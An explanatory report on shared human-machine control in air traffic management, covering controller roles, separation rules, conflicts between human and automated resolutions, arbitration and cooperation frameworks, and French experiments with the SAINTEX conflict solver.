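# Shared human-machine control in air traffic management

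## How controllers keep aircraft apart, and what sharing the control loop means

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and their flow orderly. Controllers watch the traffic on a display, work out where it is heading, and tell pilots to climb, descend, turn or change speed. In shared human-machine control, an automated system does part of this work alongside the controller, in the same airspace and at the same time. Some systems only give advice, while others send instructions to aircraft themselves. The controller and the system both work towards safe separation, orderly flow and short routes, but they may solve the same problem differently, and their solutions can conflict even when each is good on its own.

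### The sector and the two people who run it

A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each managed by one team of controllers. *The Area Controller*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the usual team in en-route control, which covers climb, cruise and the start of the descent. The executive controller talks to the pilots, issues instructions and checks that aircraft follow them. The planning controller looks further ahead for problems, drafts plans for them, and agrees with neighbouring sectors on how each flight will enter and leave. Sometimes one person does both jobs. *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes one of the newer arrangements, in which one planner serves two executives.

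SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* follows such a pair through a single climb. A pilot at flight level 320 (flight levels count hundreds of feet, so about 32,000 feet) wants to climb to 400. The planner sees that another aircraft at 400 will leave the sector at the same point, so he sets the exit level at 380. Because a third aircraft crosses at 360, he advises the executive to allow a climb only to 340 at first. Minutes later the executive notices that the flight is climbing fast enough to get past the crossing aircraft and suggests continuing to 380. The planner agrees. The executive then sees that the flight's path and that of the aircraft at 400 diverge further on. He asks the planner to obtain a direct route from the next sector, and the flight reaches 400.

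The two controllers have equal authority unless local procedures provide otherwise, whereas in a cockpit the pilot in command has final authority. Equal authority can work partly because only the executive speaks to the aircraft, so a disagreement between the controllers does not lead to competing instructions. Each also watches the other's work as far as time allows, a habit that controllers call the four-eye principle.

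Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation* of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for controllers requires 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) en route below flight level 600, and permits 3 in some well-monitored areas up to flight level 230. The FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 and 2,000 feet above it. Between flight levels 290 and 410, the 1,000-foot minimum applies only to aircraft that meet the eligibility rules in the FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*. Aircraft need only vertical or horizontal separation, so one may pass directly over another if 1,000 feet lie between them, and two at the same level are safe 5 miles apart. A conflict is a predicted loss of both vertical and horizontal separation.

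The executive controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to fly a certain heading, level, speed or route. Hansman (1999), in *The Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller and Controller/Controller Interactions*, describes a clearance as a contract between pilot and controller for a piece of airspace. Controllers send clearances by voice radio or by data link, which displays them as text in the cockpit. Pilots usually answer a voice message within seconds, but a data link exchange can take several minutes, so the rules in SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* limit data link to messages that are not time-critical. Within that limit, it carries the same content as voice, including levels, turns, direct routes and speeds. Most aircraft above flight level 285 in Single European Sky airspace must have data link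 equipment.

### The loop

SKYbrary summarizes an en-route controller's routine as a cycle of scanning, planning and executing. Dividing this cycle into smaller steps makes it easier to see which part a machine might take over.

To keep aircraft apart, controllers first observe them, looking at each for a second or two and trying not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. They then use what they see to predict where the aircraft will be. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example in which one aircraft, flying at 400 knots, is 100 miles from the point where its track crosses another's, so it will arrive there in 15 minutes. The second aircraft is 20 miles further from the crossing point but 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the second will be only 5 miles short of it.

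At five miles the aircraft are just far enough apart, but the distance is still shrinking because the second is heading for the point the first has just left. Safe separation therefore depends on the distance at the closest point of approach, and SKYbrary's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)* explains why controllers need to know it both accurately and well in advance. If it is less than the minimum plus a small buffer for uncertainty, and the controller cannot rely on vertical separation, the controller has detected a conflict.

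Next comes the choice of a strategy, a way of reaching the goal that is not yet a precise instruction. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* sets out the main options and what each one costs:

- A level change works well between aircraft in level flight, although a free level may not exist and a lower one burns more fuel.
- Speed control disturbs the flight plan least, but it acts slowly and the controller has to keep checking it.
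- A turn, or vector, can solve almost any conflict and usually lengthens the flight.
- A direct route may shorten the flight. It often needs the next sector's consent, and it can cure one conflict while causing another.
- A prescribed rate of climb or descent gets an aircraft through another's level quickly, if the aircraft can manage the rate.

No option is best in every situation, and some cannot be combined. For example, a pilot who has just slowed down may be unable to descend steeply as well. Two competent controllers can therefore resolve the same conflict differently without either being wrong.

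"Turn this aircraft behind that one" is a strategy that a pilot cannot fly until somebody specifies a heading in degrees and when to start and end the turn. The executive controller then issues the instruction and monitors the result, because winds change and an aircraft told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute may manage only 1,300. What the controller sees while monitoring becomes the observation for the next round of the loop. Independent alerts of last resort, called safety nets, back up the loop. One of them is on board the aircraft and gives pilots its own commands to climb or descend, called resolution advisories.

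### One conflict with two correct solutions

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, on tracks that cross at a right angle. Aircraft A is 40 miles from the crossing point and aircraft B is 42. There is no wind.

Since the speeds are equal, B is still 2 miles short of the crossing point when A reaches it. They are closest a few seconds later, when A is 1 mile past the point and B is 1 mile before it. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is √2, or 1.4 miles. For any pair crossing at 90 degrees and equal speeds, the closest distance is the difference between their distances to the crossing point, divided by √2. To keep 5 miles, that difference must be 5 × √2, or 7.07 miles. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives nearly the same figure as a rule of thumb. At 90 degrees, about 30 per cent of the separation is lost after the first aircraft passes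 the crossing point, so controllers should plan for 7.2 miles. At 120 degrees, half is lost, so the controller needs 10 miles at the crossing point to keep 5.

There are two ways to get from 2 miles to 7.07 by lengthening one aircraft's path. If B flies 5.07 miles further, which costs it 38 seconds, it passes behind A at exactly 5 miles. If A flies 9.07 miles further, which costs it 68 seconds, the order reverses, B goes first, and the closest distance is again exactly 5 miles. (A real controller would add a buffer to both.)

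If the controller sees the conflict and delays B while an automated system with the same data and goal delays A, then A has 49.07 miles to go and B has 47.07. The difference is 2 miles, so their closest distance is 1.4 miles and they are in conflict again. Either instruction alone would have resolved the conflict. If A flies x extra miles and B flies y extra miles, their closest distance is |2 + y − x|/√2 miles. The pair is safe when y exceeds x by at least 5.07 or x exceeds y by at least 9.07, and in conflict anywhere in between. The controller's solution and the machine's lie in different safe regions, but their sum falls between them. The same problem can occur vertically. If the controller sends A up 1,000 feet and the machine sends B up 1,000 feet, the two aircraft meet at the new level.

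Competent solvers can disagree about which aircraft to turn, even though delaying B is less disruptive and controllers usually turn the aircraft that is behind, in this case B. SKYbrary lists reasons to depart from that convention. B may have declared an emergency, or turning it may push it towards a restricted area, a third aircraft or the edge of the sector. A controller who knows of such a reason will turn A, while a system that lacks that information or weights it differently will turn B.

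The ordinary safeguards do not catch this error either. Under international rules, only one control unit may control a flight at a time, and the data link permits only one open exchange of each type with an aircraft, so a heading and a direct route cannot both be pending. These rules protect a single aircraft from contradictory orders. In the example, each aircraft receives and obeys one clear order, but the order to one aircraft conflicts with the order to the other.

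This would have been prevented if the controller had acted first and the automated system had recalculated afterwards, because the system would have found no conflict to solve. Another remedy is to settle who has authority over what, where authority means the right to have one's instruction carried out and to override or take back the other side's. Giving the machine authority over A and the human authority over B would not have helped, because each would still have had the right to give the instruction it gave. One of them needed authority over the whole conflict. Hansman reaches a similar view from the relation between pilots and controllers, who share the goal of safety but differ over efficiency, since the controller cares about the flow through the sector and the pilot about one flight. He argues that there has to be a clear hierarchy when goals differ even slightly and time is short.

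The remaining remedy is for each side to be able to see what the other is doing and why, which may be called legibility. If the automated system had detected that the controller meant B to pass behind A, it could have left A alone, or even given A a shortcut, which would have widened the gap. When both sides work from the same strategy, their separate actions can add up instead of cancelling out.

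Some experimental evidence supports the value of a common picture, though the picture was shared between people rather than between a person and a machine. Hansman reports a simulation in which six teams of pilots and controllers handled dense traffic through broken lines of storms. The pilots had weather radar, and the controllers had the same weather picture on their displays only in some runs. Controllers were demonstrably aware of the weather in 94 per cent of test cases with the shared display and in half without it. Five losses of separation occurred in 36 cases, all without the shared display. Hansman attributes two to the difficulty of guessing how pilots would steer around the storms and three to workload. Six teams and five events are too few to say how large the effect is, but the failures affected separation, not only comfort.

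He also points out that the voice channel does a lot to help controllers and pilots understand each other without their noticing. Controllers can tell from a pilot's tone and pace whether he is busy or worried, they judge his competence by how quickly he answers, and either side can add a reason to a request. The data link messages planned in 1999 had little room for reasons. An automated system that issues clearances by data link has the same limit, unless its designers provide another way to show what it is doing.

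### Advising, acting and dividing the work

*Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, a 2008 conference paper by Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, starts from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc's definition of cooperation. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to manage that interference. In the crossing example, the controller and the machine had the same goal, but they were not cooperating by Hoc's definition because they interfered with each other and nobody managed the interference.

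The paper takes a distinction between vertical and horizontal cooperation from Patrick Millot, one of its co-authors. In vertical cooperation, the machine advises and only the human acts on the traffic. For example, an arrival tool displays a recommended speed, which the controller may read out to the pilot or ignore. In horizontal cooperation, both can act, and somebody or something has to divide the tasks between them. *Cooperation between humans and machines*, from the same line of research, describes a scheme for dynamically allocating control tasks between a radar controller and an assistance tool to regulate the controller's workload.

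Vertical cooperation rules out the double solution of the crossing example because only one party issues instructions. But the controller, who is already busy, must check every piece of advice or take it on trust. Horizontal cooperation can take whole tasks off the controller, though it also makes the double solution possible.

A second set of terms describes how the agents' work fits together. Guiost and colleagues credit it to Kjeld Schmidt, a Danish researcher on cooperative work, whose framework appeared in *Cooperative work* (Schmidt, 1991). Cooperation is augmentative when agents with the same abilities split a task that is too big for one of them, as when a controller and an automated system that can both solve conflicts each take some of the conflicts in a crowded sector. It is integrative when agents with different abilities each contribute what they are good at. The planner on the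 telephone and the executive on the radio cooperate this way, as do a controller who chooses the strategy and a machine that calculates the heading. Cooperation is debative when agents with the same abilities work on the same problem and compare their results to find the best solution, as the two controllers did when they discussed whether the climbing flight could go straight on to level 380.

The same team can pass through all of these within a few minutes. Schmidt (1991) argued in *Riding a Tiger, or Computer Supported Cooperative Work* that cooperative arrangements emerge and change as the work goes on, and that building a fixed model of them into a computer system is therefore precarious. Designers of shared control face this problem. Two people can move from splitting the work to debating it by turning to each other, but a machine needs a channel for this, such as a shared screen where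 both sides post problems and strategies (the Valenciennes group calls it a common work space).

Each form of cooperation also has its own weakness. Augmentative cooperation fails when the division of work splits a conflict between human and machine, as in the crossing example. Debate takes too long when a conflict is two minutes away. In the integrative form, each side depends on the other's contribution, so a bad strategy leads to a bad solution even if the heading is calculated well.

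### Levels of automation and the costs of supervision

The level of automation is how much of the control loop the machine performs. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, reviews several tools that can be matched to stages of the loop.

The User Request Evaluation Tool, developed by the MITRE Corporation, predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and lets the planner try out an instruction on the screen before anyone issues it. The controller still chooses the instruction. A European tool, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, draws the regions that an aircraft must avoid and lets the controller drag its path clear of them. COMPAS, in service at Frankfurt since 1991, goes further and uses a single letter to propose what should happen to each arrival: speed up, do nothing, delay by up to four minutes, or hold for longer. The controller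 decides how to produce the delay. The descent advisor in NASA's Center TRACON Automation System also proposes how to produce it, including the speed or level that the controller should assign. ARC2000, a European programme, went furthest and tried to automate conflict resolution completely. Its algorithms proved difficult to develop, and parts of the work went into the Highly Interactive Problem Solver.

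More automation does not always improve results. Guiost and colleagues summarise experiments by Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999), who tested levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic on a control task. Performance was best when the human produced the solutions and the machine carried them out. When human and machine shared the decision, they did worse than when either decided alone, which casts doubt on the assumption that two decision-makers must be better than one. After the automation failed, people recovered most easily where its level had been low. The task was only inspired by air traffic control, so the results do not transfer directly to a working sector.

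The finding about recovery relates to an older concern. If the machine runs the whole loop, the controller becomes a supervisor who watches and steps in when something goes wrong. According to Guiost and colleagues' summary, Endsley named three ways this harms a person's grasp of the situation: vigilance changes when the job is monitoring, the operator's role becomes passive, and the operator gets feedback that is poorer or different in kind. Controllers call their grasp of the situation "the picture", a running mental model of where every aircraft is, where it is going and what it will do next. They build it largely by making the decisions themselves.

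Controllers could also lose skill. The National Research Council found it easy to imagine controllers coming to relay the machine's advice and gradually losing the ability to choose manoeuvres themselves, especially if the machine favours manoeuvres a human would not have chosen. It also described how the problems could combine. A good tool allows more traffic, and more complex traffic, into the sector, but the executive controller has a weaker mental picture of it because he did not decide the trajectory changes himself. If the tool then fails, he has to issue rapid instructions in harder traffic than he would have accepted without it.

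The panel based these concerns more on foresight than on measurement. In 1998 the arrival system had not been in use long enough to show whether skills decay, and the panel knew of no incident that anyone could blame on complacency. It also thought that design could avoid much of the harm. Controllers using the interactive tools still construct the solution themselves, so they keep practising. The panel suggested that some skills might even improve, such as speed control, whose effects are hard to visualise unaided. It added that controllers were more likely to think about each clearance if they had to speak it aloud than if they could send it with a keystroke.

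The available measurements were mixed. In 1995, thirty-two controllers from eight European organisations tried the research system that contained the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, a tool they liked very much. The system as a whole appeared to shift workload from the executive controller to the planner but raised the team's total, and the researchers did not find the improvement in awareness they had expected.

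Hansman would keep people in the loop because some decisions are unstructured, meaning that nobody can write reliable rules for them in advance. He considered even conflict resolution hard to automate with the optimisation methods of 1999. Better methods can allow more decisions to be automated, but decisions also become less structured when storms, equipment failures or emergencies disrupt normal operations, which is when a supervisor has to take over. Controllers in a purely supervisory role therefore need their skill and their picture of the traffic most when both have had the least exercise.

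## Proposals that describe human and machine as one control system

If a designer specifies the machine first and leaves the controller whatever work remains, the controller becomes a supervisor, with the weaknesses of that role. Several groups have instead tried to describe human and machine together, so that the designer can decide early who acts, whose instructions take priority and what each can see. Some of their proposals contain formulas or rules that a test could prove wrong, while others mainly offer terms for discussing the problem.

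### An arbiter between two sources of command

The most literal proposal, the Human As a Control Module architecture developed in the 2000s, treats the human as a component of the system. A human module and an automation module work in parallel, receiving the same flight data and each producing commands. A third module, the arbiter, determines how much of each command reaches the aircraft.

It does this in three steps. Using a model of the aircraft, it simulates how the aircraft would move under the human's command and under the machine's. From the results it gives each command a weight between 0 and 1, and the two weights add up to 1. Then it combines them, so that the aircraft receives

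u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the human's command, x₂ is the machine's, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Authority becomes a number that can change from moment to moment. While the human keeps the aircraft within a defined safe range of flight, he has all of it. If his command would take the aircraft out of that range, weight shifts to the machine.

The designers wanted to resolve an old dilemma over whether automation should be able to lock out the human, to protect against human error, or the human should be able to override the automation, to protect against automation error. Neither rule is right every time. They cite the Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, where the pilot tried to land without knowing that the autopilot was in go-around mode, and the pilot and the autopilot worked against each other.

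They tested the arbiter in numerical simulations, first for the cockpit. In 2002 a Boeing 747-400 met turbulence at about 40,000 feet, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot's quick, large inputs made the nose swing up and down. In a simulated replay, the vertical acceleration changed by up to 3.4 g without the arbiter and 1.1 g with it, a reduction of 68 per cent. Leaving the autopilot on would have done nearly as well, with a change of 1.2 g. The designers reasonably argue that the autopilot can't always be counted on to cope, so authority should go to whichever of the pilot and the autopilot can fly better in the situation. In a stronger gust, which they gave a probability of about one in a million, the autopilot alone produced 2.0 g. When it dropped out in the original turbulence and the pilot did nothing, the figure was 2.6 g.

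The second test concerned air traffic control. Under a concept called subliminal control, a ground system resolves conflicts by sending small changes of speed or climb rate straight to the aircraft's flight computer, without involving the controller. The controller cannot see what the system is doing, and the system does not receive the controller's radio instructions. In the simulation, the controller told a Boeing 747-100 to descend 1,000 to 4,000 feet at constant speed, while the ground system slowed it by 5 feet per second, or about 3 knots. The change in vertical acceleration was about 50% larger than with one command alone. The arbiter reduced this change by mixing the two commands and giving the controller's command less weight in the first moments.

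Although the arbiter makes the ride smoother, it does not ensure separation. With the arbiter, the aircraft descended and held its airspeed, as the controller had ordered. If the ground system had needed the lower speed to keep it clear of another aircraft, the arbiter would have discarded that solution. Mixing is worse when the commands are alternatives. Suppose the controller commands a 20-degree left turn to avoid another aircraft, and the machine commands a 20-degree right turn. With equal weights, the aircraft flies straight on into the conflict. The arbiter cannot detect this because it checks the motion of only one aircraft.

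The designers described the architecture as immature and left traffic with several aircraft for future work. They also acknowledged that it works only as well as its model of the aircraft. Within those limits, a designer can use the architecture to set how far a human command may go before the machine takes over, and a simulation can reveal a poorly chosen threshold.

### Six levels and a timeline

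*A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) describes the thinking behind commands rather than the commands themselves. Lundberg and Johansson, of Linköping University in Sweden, object that older models assume one automated system at one level of automation, with either the system or the human acting. Real control rooms may contain several systems, including some added later that barely communicate with each other, and the operator may act on the same process at the same time as these systems.

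Their Joint Control Framework places every perception, decision and action on one of six levels, from understanding the situation down to physical action. The framework suits the crossing of aircraft A and B from the previous section. Suppose the controller delays A to keep B clear of a restricted area, while the automated system delays B, which loses less time.

| Level | What belongs there | Controller | Automated system |
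|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | A conflict on crossing tracks | The same |
| 5. Effects | Overall goals | 5 miles of separation, little delay | The same |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Keeping B clear of the restricted area matters more than delay | The least delay matters most |
| 3. Generic | The general plan | A passes behind B | B passes behind A |
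| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this case | A flies 9.07 miles further | B flies 5.07 miles further |
| 1. Physical | Objects and direct action | A new heading for A | A new heading for B |

The controller and the machine have the same picture of the situation and the same goals, but different priorities. Displaying the machine's goals would therefore be useless to this controller, since he already shares them. Before B receives its heading, he needs to see the machine's plan to send B behind A.

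The second part of the framework deals with this timing. Lundberg and Johansson draw six parallel lines, one for each level, in a chart they call the Score, after sheet music. Time runs from left to right, and the analyst marks the points where the human or the machine perceives, decides or acts. In the crossing example, the controller and the machine both perceive the aircraft's positions on the physical line, both choose a plan on the generic line, and both send a heading, but neither has a point for perceiving the other's plan. The controller learns of the machine's plan only on the physical line, when B starts to turn, and by then A has received its heading too. A designer can add the missing perception point to the chart and choose how long before the action it should come.

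Lundberg and Johansson chart two of their own cases. In the first, a controller in a control tower simulator clears an aircraft to land. He checks its position and call sign, the wind and the runway, which are all on the physical level, but he has to decide whether the aircraft is ready and clear to land, which they place at the level of frames. He has to connect the two levels himself. In the second, an operator uses a prototype for managing drones over a city. He sees congestion as a heat map and sets a limit on it, and the system then lets fewer drones take off, so perception, decision and action are all at the level of values. The heat map spares him from judging congestion from the movements of individual drones, but if he doubts it, he has to work back down from the heat map to find out how the system produced it.

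It is similarly hard for the machine to infer what the human is doing. Eye tracking may not show which task a controller is working on, since different tasks can involve the same glances. His actions are more informative. A landing clearance implies that he has checked the runway, so a system that records his gaze could check whether he looked at it and then continue to monitor the runway.

The framework is useful for finding gaps but predicts little. An analyst can use it to chart a good system or a bad one, and no chart would count as evidence against it. It does suggest the hypothesis that operators do worse when a display gives information at one level and they have to decide at another. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of controllers the same facts at different levels, but Lundberg and Johansson had not done so. More importantly, as they acknowledge, they had not validated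 the framework in a completed design cycle or measured how difficult it is to apply compared with other frameworks.

### When the machine has to ask

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg turned the notation into rules, which brought it closer to being testable. They describe autonomy as degrading when an automated system reaches a problem that it cannot or is not allowed to solve alone. The system would then consult the controller as a colleague and continue working, instead of suddenly handing over.

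In one example, flights SAS123 and KLM456 will cross at the same level with less than 5 miles between them. The automated system has already ruled out changes of speed and level. Turning SAS123 slightly right would be the most efficient solution, but would take it too close to the next sector. A typical rule keeps aircraft 2.5 miles from the border, half the separation minimum, so that aircraft on either side are always at least 5 miles apart. A left turn would obey the rule but take longer. A human controller might call the neighbouring sector and ask for an exception. The system has neither the authority nor the means to do that, so it must decide whether, when and how to ask the controller.

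The wording of the machine's questions depends on the level at which the controller is working. In this imagined system, the controller sets goals and coordinates with others, while the machine solves individual conflicts. To answer a question about whether to turn SAS123 left or right, he would have to reconstruct the conflict. Nylin and colleagues instead propose a message stating that the best solution takes SAS123 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rule allows and that the machine has found no conflicting traffic in the next sector, then asking whether this is acceptable. The controller can decide this without reconstructing the conflict. The designer fixes the level of such messages in advance so that the controller knows what to expect.

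The timing, by contrast, varies with the situation. The system works back from the last point at which the turn would still have the intended effect and reserves a fixed minimum time for the controller to think. He can set a limit on how early it may consult him. Within these limits, it uses eye tracking and a record of his inputs to find a moment when he isn't busy. If there is none, it turns SAS123 left without consulting him. It does the same if he doesn't reply, so a failed consultation adds some extra miles but doesn't reduce safety. Alarms and back-up systems still handle critical problems.

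These rules are testable, which is a strength. A trial might show that controllers answer the left-or-right question just as quickly as the other one, or that they find the other one harder to trust because it hides the geometry. Nylin and colleagues report no such trial and give no response times or errors for controllers. Since the automation did not exist, they scripted the aircraft's movements in a real-time simulator and used the playback to draw their charts.

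Nylin and colleagues' boldest claim is that the controller no longer needs to monitor the automation. They base this on their charts, which show only three processes: the controller's work, the machine's work, and the machine's observation of the controller. Monitoring by the controller would have been a fourth. But the researchers drew the charts themselves, so the missing process doesn't show what controllers would do in practice. A controller who is responsible for the traffic may well monitor the machine whether or not the design requires it, and only a trial with controllers could settle that. Nylin and colleagues also compare the pair to musicians in an ensemble, who need not be able to play one another's parts. The analogy doesn't fit a controller who may have to take over the machine's work partway through.

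### What the controllers' federation asks for

The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) sets out the position of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). The group borrows the term "joint cognitive system" from the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who argued for studying how people and technology perform together rather than each in isolation. According to IFATCA, controllers should stay in control and know what the technology is doing. The technology should amplify controllers' abilities instead of replacing controllers, and designers should develop it with them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), which covers power networks, railways and air traffic management, also proposes that AI should enhance human decisions rather than replace them.

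The group objects to dividing the work function by function because automating one function changes the rest of the job, and somebody still has to interpret the machine's output and take responsibility for it. The division also tends to follow what designers can automate, so controllers get the rest, typically the cases that were too complicated or unusual to program.

A list of functions can miss how controllers shift risk and effort between themselves and others in bad weather. When a controller lets a pilot fly around a storm cell, the flight becomes safer but the controller's own traffic becomes more complicated. On severe weather days, controllers often skip some coordination procedures to cope with the load. Everyone involved more or less understands these shifts. A machine that took over "coordination" as a separate function could upset that arrangement even if it did its own task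 correctly.

IFATCA would therefore drop scales of automation levels altogether. It criticises the scale used in European air traffic research, whose top level has no human in it. IFATCA argues that designers would have to foresee every situation to reach that level, which no human controller does either. Designers need less foresight for a machine that shares the work, provided that it detects its limits early enough for somebody else to act.

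Nylin and colleagues summarise the same dispute among researchers over levels of automation. Jeffrey Bradshaw and others criticised the idea that work can switch between human and machine without affecting the system. David Kaber replied that these critics were confusing levels of automation with levels of autonomy, and that engineers eventually have to specify who does what in which situation. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning answered that levels predict workload poorly in complex work. Both sides have a point, but IFATCA cannot easily avoid Kaber's. In the crossing example, the second heading would still go out even if the pair were called a joint system. IFATCA's rule that the human stays in control means the controller's plan should prevail, but engineers would still have to program the machine to wait for it.

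Some of the group's claims are also difficult to test, such as its claim that surprises will always make human controllers necessary. Any machine failure would confirm this, and a success could just mean that the surprise hadn't come yet. The federation also has a stake in the answer because its members' jobs depend on it. The group's claim that a machine that takes over routine tasks will help a busy controller but harm an idle one, who needs something to do to stay alert, is more useful because an experiment could refute it. If it is true, a fixed division of tasks will be wrong for part of every day, although the group concedes that automation that adapts to workload might solve the problem.

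The guidance sets out four steps for those introducing a new tool. They document why they want it, rate its effect on each of ten controller competencies from −2 to +2, study how controllers actually do the work, and test the tool up to its limits, including in heavy traffic and bad weather. The group admits that it is unclear who should do the rating, since controllers know the job, designers know the technology, and a controller who dislikes the project may rate the tool too low.

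One of its design principles concerns whether a tool should offer one solution or several. A single solution is quick to read, but it has to suit many controllers and situations. Several solutions are technically easier to get right and more likely to include the one the controller wants, but reading them takes attention he may not have when the sector is busy. The group leaves the choice to the designer and says its findings have yet to be validated. The group was still at work two years later, when it presented IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) to the federation's conference in Bucharest.

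## The French experiments: from handing over conflicts to handing over strategies

Most of these proposals remained on paper or in numerical simulations, but a research group at the University of Valenciennes in northern France tested its ideas on professional controllers in the 1990s and 2000s. Its first machine took over whole conflicts from the controller. The controllers' objections led the group to study how people share the work of resolving a conflict, and then to build a machine that left the choice of strategy to the controllers.

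### A machine that solves conflicts alone

The machine, SAINTEX, was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' practice. Its name is a French acronym for an experimental system to control night traffic. At night, aircraft can fly straight across a sector from entry point to exit point. SAINTEX could not handle the routes past several radio beacons that aircraft follow by day.

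Within that limit, SAINTEX ran the whole control loop for a conflict, as *Cooperation between humans and machines* describes. It extended the tracks of the aircraft in or near the sector to find conflicts, sorted them by type, such as head-on or crossing, and picked out those it could solve, which in the first version were conflicts between two aircraft in level flight. For each one, it calculated a turn for one aircraft and when to order it. If SAINTEX was responsible for the conflict, it sent the instruction at that time. Once the aircraft had passed each other, it instructed the turned aircraft to return to its original heading.

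The group used the term "dynamic task allocation" for this way of dividing conflicts between controller and machine. The division changed with the traffic, so a busy controller could hand simple conflicts to the machine and keep the hard ones. Each task was a complete conflict, from detection to the last instruction, and any conflict involving a third aircraft stayed with the controller. One side therefore had authority over both aircraft, unlike in the crossing example, where neither the controller nor the machine did.

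The researchers used a simulator called SPECTRA to try two ways of allocating conflicts between the executive controller and SAINTEX. In explicit allocation, the controller started with every conflict. The display used colour to mark the ones SAINTEX could solve, and showed the turn SAINTEX proposed and the deadline for ordering it. If the controller felt overloaded, he could hand one of these conflicts to SAINTEX and take it back later. In implicit allocation, a program estimated the demands on the controller. When they exceeded a set maximum, it gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not reverse the decision or instruct the two aircraft.

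Nine qualified controllers worked in an imaginary sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Eight of them rated the session without help as the most demanding. Of these eight, four found implicit allocation the easiest and four found explicit allocation the easiest. There were fewer near misses per conflict with either kind of help, and the rate was lower when SAINTEX took more of the conflicts. Practice may explain some of these gains. Lemoine Pacaux (1998) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, that all the controllers worked first without help, then with explicit allocation and finally with implicit allocation.

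Six civil aviation engineers with little experience of real control also took part. Both they and the controllers preferred the type of allocation under which they performed worse. The controllers left far fewer conflicts unresolved under implicit allocation, but they preferred explicit allocation because it let them take a conflict back. This mattered all the more to them because they were legally responsible for any error. The engineers did better under explicit allocation but preferred implicit allocation because it spared them the work of allocating.

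### The planner decides who solves what

Both ways of allocating conflicts had faults that a more capable SAINTEX would not have fixed. Explicit allocation required the executive controller to look ahead and decide which conflicts to hand over while he was solving others. Implicit allocation came too late. If a controller with time to spare started on a simple conflict and one with three aircraft then appeared, he became overloaded, but the program could no longer move the simple conflict to SAINTEX.

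In a second version of SPECTRA, the group therefore brought in the planning controller, whose job already includes looking ahead and protecting the executive from overload. A program called PLAF helped the planning controller by treating the executive's work as a scheduling problem. It described each task by its earliest start time (r), its deadline (d) and its duration (p). The executive can do a task only if p is less than d − r. Two tasks may each meet that condition and still not fit together. If the executive can start both at 10:00, must finish both by 10:05 and needs three minutes for each, he has six minutes of work to do in five.

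PLAF searched the upcoming traffic for groups of tasks like this. It tried to split each group so that the tasks left to the executive no longer overlapped and SAINTEX could solve all the others. If no such split existed, PLAF displayed the overload and left the controllers to resolve it another way.

Three pairs of controllers from the centre at Reims tried the new arrangement, with about sixty aircraft an hour, far more than the sector would normally accept. Each pair worked once without help, once allocating conflicts themselves, and once with PLAF making the first allocation, which only the planner could change. This time the researchers varied the order. Lemoine Pacaux counted the losses of separation:

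| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Controllers allocate | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| PLAF allocates first | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Every pair did better with help than without, though each figure comes from a single session. The scenarios contained about 30 conflicts that SAINTEX could not solve and only 6 that it could. Handing over those 6 may have freed the executive's attention for the rest. But only the sessions with help included a display of predicted conflicts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of handing over conflicts.

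It also did not show that the work became lighter. The controllers filled in the Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort, and Lemoine Pacaux found no pattern in the answers. She suggests that there were too few controllers or that they had too little training with the questionnaire. She also suspects that controllers relieved of a task spent the time on work they would otherwise have neglected, so their total workload stayed the same.

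The evidence that the work became more orderly is better, though indirect. Without help, controllers tended to put aircraft at intermediate levels to gain time before moving them to the levels in their flight plans. These level changes had a frequency of 52.7 per cent without help and 31 per cent with it. Lemoine Pacaux concludes that controllers without help planned less and reacted more.

The planner was also a reasonable judge of when the executive needed relief. Every five minutes, the executive rated his own workload on a seven-point scale, and the planner rated the executive's. The planner's ratings were somewhat high and somewhat early, but they rose and fell with the executive's own. According to *Cooperation between humans and machines*, all the executives preferred the planner to do the allocating because he had more information sooner.

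Controllers in the simulator gave instructions through the screen, without radio or telephone, so they lost the overheard information from pilots and neighbouring sectors that they normally rely on. Some of the errors came from this change, and Hansman made a similar point about the voice channel. The number of errors in these sessions is therefore a poor guide to error rates in a real control room.

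### Why the controllers did not trust SAINTEX

The executives trusted the planner's decision to give a conflict to SAINTEX, but they went on checking what SAINTEX did with it, because it took no account of weather, military areas, aircraft breakdowns or the behaviour of pilots. Its turns also used more fuel and time than they thought necessary. They considered it useless in the traffic of the day, because a controller who handed conflicts to it would not have had enough to do. The planners wanted to be able to change the time of an instruction or the strategy behind it.

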